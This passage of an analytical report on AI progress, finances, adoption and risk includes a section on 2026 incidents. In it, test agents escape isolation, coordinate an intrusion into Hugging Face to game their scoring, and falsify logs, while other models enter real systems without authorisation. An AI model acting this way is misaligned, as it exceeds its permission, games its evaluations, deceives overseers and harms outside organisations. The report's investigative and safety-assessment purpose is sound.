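One disappointing model would be weak evidence of a stall, as GPT-5 showed, and even a year without measured progress might not be enough to establish one. METR's estimates for leading models were about the same in March 2024 as in March 2023, then grew at the fastest rate on record.

The evidence for a stall would be stronger if successive models from several developers made almost no progress for two years on new, difficult tests that people do well on, despite using much more computing power. A flaw in one test or a mistake by one company would not easily explain that result. Success rates inside AI companies would be equally informative if the companies kept the mix of tasks fixed. A stall caused by a shortage of chips or power would look different, because training runs would stop growing first.

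A stall is also different from a slowdown. If time horizons doubled only once a year from now on, less than a third as often as in METR's latest estimate, a horizon of 40 working hours would still grow to 640 hours, about four months of work, by the end of 2030. Sceptics could fairly say that the recent trend had broken, but AI would not have stagnated.

No stall of this kind is visible in mathematics, coding or puzzles. The record for research judgement is too short to tell whether progress there has stalled. METR has only a few tasks that test it, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. AI could therefore stay below human level at research judgement for years while the best-known charts kept rising.

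## Money, adoption and productivity

Better test scores do not guarantee higher sales. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but the company's revenue was about the same at the end of that month as two months earlier. Economic data bear on whether AI is a bubble, meaning that investors have put in more money than later earnings will support, and on whether AI is spreading into productive use. People often merge these two questions, but the answer to both can be yes, as it was for the railways and the internet.

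### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The dollar increase also shrank, from roughly $7 billion to $5.4 billion, so the larger base does not fully explain the slowdown. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, growth would have been about 52%.

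Anthropic made a large loss, a small loss or a profit, depending on the measure. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the company records a larger obligation but pays no extra cash. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $567 million, after a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive computing power bought on short contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, it made an operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

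Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its losses. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

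Anthropic could probably pay the first year's bill without any growth. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81 billion by selling shares. It is betting on growth to pay the remaining $825 billion. If that amount fell due evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

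OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from leaks. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue usually means one period's revenue extended to a full year, so a company that takes in $4.2 billion in a month can report $50 billion regardless of what it earns in the next eleven. There is no standard method, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini which one it uses.

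OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and reportedly has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. OpenAI replies that its revenue from business customers doubled, on an annualised basis, during the third quarter.

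Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and Anthropic and Google were competing hard for the same customers. Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will help show whether customers switched suppliers or stopped increasing their spending. Few people had predicted that revenue would be as high as it was when the slowdown began. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, one of the boldest forecasts, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

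### Testing for a bubble

Wang and Chen start from the definition of a bubble in financial economics. They divide the price of an asset (P) into a fundamental value (F), which is what its future earnings are worth today, and a bubble component (B), which buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price:

P = F + B

A bubble component can last only while it grows. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst and this component will fall to zero. To compensate them, the component must grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives, because 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. Economists therefore test for explosive prices, which grow faster the higher they get, and repeat the test over many stretches of data to date the start and end of each episode. Other methods detect price swings that speed up as a crash approaches, or measure hype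 in news and company reports.

Explosive prices do not prove a bubble, because expected earnings may have risen just as fast. Wang and Chen therefore also compare the price with an estimate of fundamental value:

residual exuberance = log P − log F

F is hard to estimate. Suppose a share costs $150 and will pay $5 next year, and the discount rate is 10%. If the payments grow by 5% a year for ever, the share is worth 5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100, and the price is 50% too high. If they grow by 7%, it is worth $167 and the price is 10% too low. Whether this share looks like a bubble therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in growth, and nobody can predict growth that accurately.

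Wang and Chen recommend combining these tests with measures of whether investment in equipment is paying for itself, and applying them separately to each part of the industry. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. Chip makers have large earnings that support their share prices. Nvidia, the leading supplier, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Wang and Chen find more signs of a bubble among highly valued private developers of AI models, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

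Wang and Chen's verdict relies on judgement, since much of the paper reviews earlier research and sets out an illustrative plan for the tests. Dividing the industry also has a weakness, because Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending. If the model developers' valuations are a bubble, some of Nvidia's earnings depend on that bubble. But the conclusion fits research they cite on earlier booms, which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely without necessarily lowering the average return.

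In *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) looked for an earlier warning of financial bubbles in scientists' citations. They started with influential papers, including those that introduced the World Wide Web and the transformer (the design behind today's language models). They collected up to 200 papers that cited each one, then papers citing those, and so on. From these they built yearly networks of authors for 1994–2001 and 2017–2024, and measured how tightly the authors were connected and how often they worked together. They then checked whether the relationship between research and markets in the dot-com era could predict share prices and new listings in the AI era.

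It could not do so reliably, although one group of AI researchers had patterns of influence like those of the dot-com years. Chelikavada and Bennett infer that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. Because the result fits both answers, it should not much change anyone's estimate of whether AI is a bubble. The method is also based on only one bubble, and its data end in 2024, before much of the spending. The limit of 200 citing papers has little effect on ordinary papers but excludes most citations of the famous papers at the centre of each network.

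Neither study can settle whether AI is a bubble, because the answer depends on earnings in the 2030s. The companies' accounts show that Anthropic's revenue must keep growing quickly for years to justify the investment, even as competitors push its prices down.

### How much AI people use at work

Surveys of AI use give answers between 5% and 69%, mainly because they count different things.

| Survey | What it counts | Latest result |
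|---|---|---|
| Adoption tracker | US work hours in which people use generative AI | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| US Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US Census Bureau | The same, for businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% (average to October 2026) |
| Adoption tracker | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
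| Northeastern University | US workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% (summer 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives say they use AI | 69% (early 2026) |

The share of work hours spent using generative AI is the best single measure of how deeply AI has spread. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports 4.1% for 2024, and Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 6.3% for May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* shows a fall to 5.3% in August, when the share of workers using generative AI also fell, from 45.2% to 40.5%.

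The August decline is probably too large to be chance alone, since the tracker's nine surveys have averaged more than 4,000 respondents each. It could reflect summer holidays, a change in who answered or a real fall in use, and only later surveys can show which. Workers who used generative AI used it for about 14% of their hours in May and 13% in August, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week.

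The Census Bureau's figures are lower because the bureau counts each business once, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data, shows adoption rising from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026.

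Changes in the Census Bureau's question about AI use make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show large firms giving up on AI, as their use fell from around 14% to 12%. On the new question, large firms' use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, which may again make results harder to compare over time.

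*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 38,375 American adults and found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

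### Productivity so far

US output per hour grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which raised the first estimate given in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth began before ChatGPT existed and is close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

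The adoption tracker gives a rough idea of how much AI could have added to productivity growth. Workers said generative AI saved them 1.6% of all work hours in 2024 and 2.1% in August 2026. If they had turned every extra hour saved into output, AI would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The effect could be smaller, because people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something else. It could also be larger, because hours saved leave out better work and tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI.

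*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year and well short of an economic transformation. The productivity J-curve is one reason gains might come late, but these figures cannot show whether they will.

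### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In August 2025 newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

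The 95% figure covers specialised tools built or adapted for a particular business task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use that users or executives said had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore included many organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%. General chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations piloting one and 40% deploying one.

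The sample was small and not random. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. The researchers assessed returns about six months after a pilot, which is too soon for projects that require a company to reorganise its work. Their group also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommended agents as the remedy.

The report is still reasonable evidence that specialised AI tools were hard to introduce in early 2025, but it cannot support an exact failure rate and does not cover models released since then. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is a much better source for the claim that most firms had seen little benefit.

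### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their thesis that a better model affects society only after someone builds a product around it, organisations adopt the product, and people change their habits, rules and ways of working. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

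Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling. They expect AI to become far more advanced and still spread gradually, so they reject the idea that disappointment with GPT-5 supported them. They also point to forecasts published in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were wrong even about the direction of change.

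Reported use fits the thesis that AI adoption depends on more than capability. METR's time horizon for leading models grew 180-fold between March 2024 and February 2026, while the share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about half between 2024 and May 2026. The units are not comparable, but use should have risen much more if it depended only on capability. When the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

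Revenue fits less well with slow change in the average firm. Anthropic's grew 12-fold in a year, far faster than any measure of how many people use AI. A small group of heavy users could explain the difference, especially if they run agents that work for hours unattended. A survey of working hours would miss most of that work because it counts only the time people spend using AI. Revenue can also grow very fast while the average firm changes slowly, because it is still small compared with the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of nearly $120 billion, about a thousandth of the world's economic output.

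Critics reply that AI may speed its own adoption. Companies had to rebuild their factories before electricity made them more productive, but a chatbot runs on phones and computers people already own. According to the adoption tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Agents can also do some of the work that used to slow adoption, such as connecting a new system to old software, cleaning up data and training staff. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does may not need that connection.

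This reply works best for obstacles that consist of skilled labour. Agents cannot so easily supply a regulator's approval, an insurer's consent, a manager's trust or someone to hold responsible for mistakes. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of obstacle takes more time to overcome. If the critics are right, each new generation of models should reach widespread use faster than the last, even in fields such as medicine and law. Surveys so far rarely separate one generation of models from another, so their results cannot be used to test this.

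Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. Nearly everyone agrees that a model has no effect until someone uses it. The more important claim for forecasting is that the later steps take decades, and it could be wrong.

### What a crash would do

If investors lost confidence and spending on AI halved, the effect on existing uses would be very different from the effect on the most advanced models.

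The case for existing uses of AI is strong because the technology keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell much faster, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with 47-fold for 18 months at the average rate.

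At the average rate, a customer whose budget halves can soon buy as much as before. If the budget's buying power falls by a factor of k and costs fall by a factor of f each year, the wait is:

months = 12 × log k ÷ log f

With k = 2 and f = 13, this is a little over three months. After a year, half the money would buy 6.5 times as much work of the same quality.

A crash could weaken this effect. OpenAI sells at a loss, so investors are paying for part of today's service, and without them sellers might raise prices. Costs fall partly because companies invest in better chips and more efficient models, so with less investment they would probably fall more slowly. The table shows how long a customer with half the budget would wait in less favourable cases. The slower rates in it are invented.

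| Yearly fall in cost | Prices unchanged by the crash | Prices double in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 15 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 41 months |

Even in the worst of these cases, customers would regain their buying power within three and a half years. It would also help them that creditors of a bankrupt data-centre owner would rather sell computing time cheaply than leave the machines idle, and that nobody can recall models people have already downloaded. But chips do not last as long as railway lines or buried cables, so the cheap leftover capacity would run out within years, not decades.

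The fall in costs that Epoch AI measured gives much less protection to frontier training, the development of models that surpass all existing ones. Its figure is for the cost of matching a score that some model has already reached. That is easier partly because developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones, whereas a frontier developer has no stronger model whose outputs it can use. Some of the savings, such as those from better chips and training methods, carry over, but a company at the frontier normally uses them to train a stronger model at a higher total cost rather than to save money.

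The effect on frontier training depends mostly on whether spending starts growing again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer planned to spend $10 billion on training this year and to triple that every year, reaching $90 billion in two years. If the crash cuts this year's budget to $5 billion and growth then resumes at the planned rate, the developer stays about eight months behind its plan. If the budget stays at $5 billion, after two years it is one-eighteenth of what was planned. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, pre-training with one-eighteenth of the computing power would leave a model's prediction error about 16% higher. Companies would also have less computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

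If investors lost confidence, long contracts would delay the cuts in spending. Anthropic owes $70 billion for the next 12 months, so it could not halve its spending at once without renegotiating or defaulting. British railway companies likewise kept building for years after their shares collapsed. If revenue fell, long contracts would also make the damage worse, because a company with fixed bills has to cut whatever it can, including research staff and experiments.

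A crash would therefore affect the two parts of stagnation differently. Capabilities could stop improving much, at least until investment recovered, and a forecaster should then lower the chance of rapid transformation in the next few years. AI staying confined to a limited range of tasks is much less likely, because firms could keep finding uses for models that were already good enough and getting cheaper. A crash would confine AI in this way only if customers also decided that the work was not worth even the lower price.

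## Evidence that AI could cause serious harm

Existing AI models would remain in use after a crash, so any dangers they pose would remain too. People disagree about how serious those dangers are, and sceptics point out that people exaggerate warnings as well as promises.

### The record of past warnings

In 2001, the EU's European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of cases in which officials had ignored signs of danger from hazards such as asbestos. The agency also looked for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

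The second volume returned to the question. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called overregulation and checked them against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that it did not exist. Four cases qualified, or about 5%:

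- the US programme of mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- extra maize that US officials had farmers plant in 1971, in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on and cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

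The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency's approach, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that this definition leaves out every alarm that regulators ignored. The objection is fair if the question is how often warnings are wrong. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism was false and led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it as a false alarm because no government had restricted vaccination.

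In the review, about 29 cases were real risks, 29 were unsettled and 30 were neither. If only the four strict cases were false alarms, 29 of the 33 settled cases, or about 88%, were real. If all 30 were false alarms, the share falls to about 49%. Critics had picked these cases as examples of overreaction, so neither figure is a base rate for warnings in general. Most of the cases also involved chemicals, diseases and other hazards that scientists already knew how to study. The review is a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because someone calls it a scare, but it is very weak evidence about AI.

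Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on this "Year 2000 bug", and little went wrong. According to The Conversation, South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare and also escaped serious trouble, because suppliers had distributed corrected software worldwide.

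In *Y2K*, the economist Quiggin sets out the case that sceptics had made in advance. They recommended "fix on failure", which meant repairing most systems only when they broke. Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000, as computers began handling dates from 2000 onwards. As 1999 passed without a serious incident, the sceptics predicted that little would happen even to organisations that had not prepared, and they were right.

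Shared repairs can explain why standard software worked in unprepared countries, but not why programs that organisations wrote for themselves caused so little trouble. The bug was real, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Warnings about AI will be equally hard to judge afterwards if developers' precautions work. Forecasters can make them easier to judge by stating beforehand what they expect to happen where nobody takes precautions.

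### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

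The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

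The investigation had gaps. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its data was missing some of the activity, and it did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic later judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

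Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, missed a fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

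Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 28 intrusions. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask a model to hack anything. But developers run their models so many times that even rare faults can cause repeated incidents.

These cases are strong evidence that AI agents sometimes break into real organisations without anyone telling them to, but weaker evidence of a future catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and METR's findings do not suggest that they were trying to gain lasting power. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The first part of that judgement has better support than the second, because one incident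 cannot show whether the next will be larger. The falsified records are, however, a reason to think that investigators could have more trouble reconstructing the next one.

### Tests of hacking ability

Tests show what AI agents could do if someone directed them, beyond what they have already done in real incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over Zero Energy.

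*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. Most runs took longer than the five hours in the headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

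Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company:

- The models' safeguards against hacking were off.
- Automated protection was running, but no security staff or AI defenders responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

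The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment. This may have made the test harder in some ways, because attackers often get in by deceiving employees or exploiting old machines. AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the models' results.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. A high refusal rate alone does not make a model safe, although real attempts are not independent and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers risky.

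AISI's result also makes progress look more sudden than it was. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump when an attack has many steps. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance of success, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 95% raises that to about 60%.

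The tests support a forecast of cheaper and more frequent attacks by people with access to such models. They are much less useful for predicting the total damage, which also depends on who gets access and whether defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to reassess their defences.

### A trial with biology novices

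A bigger fear is that AI could help people without scientific training make biological weapons. AI models score well on written tests of virology, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI supplies that skill.

In an eight-week study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

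Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But the AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI reduced success.

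The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. The top of the estimated range for the core tasks was a 2.35-fold increase, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 15%.

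The trial's results may not hold for later models. The best models at the start of the trial included OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was released only about two weeks before the end. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong materials. People are also becoming more skilled at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

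Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and success would have been even rarer if they had. But they were novices, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same model by recognising its mistakes. The results lower the estimate of danger from novices using mid-2025 models, but they are weak evidence about the danger from later models or from experts.

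### Jobs and labour's share of income

Economic disruption is the serious harm that would be easiest to see in official statistics. So far there is little sign of it, as the Census Bureau's survey of firms showed.

National employment totals can hide losses in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could have caused part of this pattern. The study accounted for changes that affected all of a firm's workers equally, but a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, whether or not it uses AI.

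Labour's share of US income has reached a record low. International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

AI could be lowering labour's share of income because firms are replacing workers, or because spending on data centres is raising profits at chip makers and other suppliers. In the second case, the share can fall without any worker losing anything. If workers receive 50 of an economy's income of 100, and the AI boom adds 1 to profits and nothing to pay, their share falls to 49.5%. But the share has been falling, with interruptions, since the early 1970s, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms.

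The fall in young people's employment is better evidence of harm from AI than the fall in labour's share of income, but neither comes close to showing mass unemployment. The case for expecting greater harm depends mostly on future adoption of AI. If AI were the main cause of job losses, they should grow fastest where firms use it most, even when interest rates are falling and the economy is growing.

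### Contained incidents, artificial tests and interested parties

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still doubt that serious harm is likely. The break-ins did no large-scale damage, and most happened in tests that developers had set up badly. AISI's network was a simulation. Many people who describe the dangers also benefit from attention to them, since AI companies want to sell powerful products and safety organisations need funding.

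The lack of a disaster so far is weak reassurance, because there have been so few incidents. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four cases and AISI's incident make six. If each had an independent 39% chance of turning into something much worse, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did. The record is therefore compatible with either a high or a negligible risk of escalation.

It is also unclear how much the defences helped. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, after the models had entered outside systems.

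The complaint that the tests are artificial is stronger. Success against a simulated network with no security staff does not show that a model could defeat a bank's security team, and the tests switched off safeguards that most users face. But the systems at Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's cases were real. Developers also run their own models without safeguards for tests like these, and anyone who stole a model could run it without them too.

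Interested parties have reasons to understate dangers as well as to exaggerate them. The break-ins embarrassed companies that sell AI to cautious businesses, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, apart from what the report notes, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions.

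The biology trial is evidence against the suspicion that such research always finds danger. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and then published a result much less alarming than experts had predicted. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work on biological risks. More tests by people who depend on neither the companies nor the safety organisations would make the evidence more convincing.

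### Harms that need no further progress

Some of these harms could grow even if no developer ever trained a better model. More than a year before AISI's latest test, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These reports show that people try to misuse existing models. They cover only cases that Anthropic caught, so they cannot show how common misuse is or how much damage AI added.

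| Harm | Evidence from existing AI | How it could grow without better models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models took over a well-protected simulated network | More attackers get access, and costs fall |
| Fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns | People have tried to use Claude for all three | Governments and criminals adopt tools that already work |
| Job losses | Employment has fallen among young workers in exposed occupations | Firms reorganise work around existing models |
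| Biological weapons | No significant help to novices from mid-2025 models | Experts or better-trained users may get more from models released since |
| Lasting loss of human control | Agents acted outside their instructions for days | Probably little, because it seems to need more capable systems |

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of serious harm that AI could cause. If the cost of using AI kept falling at the average rate Epoch AI estimated, the cost of an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's would drop from $168 to about $13 in a year. Even if today's best models stopped improving, models that anyone can download could catch up with them, and users can remove the safeguards from downloaded models.

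A halt in progress would help defenders too. They could use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, without stronger models being released that could find new ones. Large technology companies could probably make these repairs within months. Hospitals, local governments and factories often run old equipment that they cannot easily update or switch off, so they could remain exposed for years.

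Job losses could also continue after AI progress stopped, because most firms have not yet reorganised their work around the models they can already buy. But slow adoption would give workers more time to change occupations, so the same number of lost jobs would do less damage spread over twenty years than over two.

It is much harder to imagine existing models escaping human control and causing human extinction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers, and their activity dropped sharply when many of their runs ended. To escape human control permanently, AI systems would have to get their own computing power and keep it running while people tried to shut them down, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to that.

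## Probabilities and scenarios from experts and forecasters

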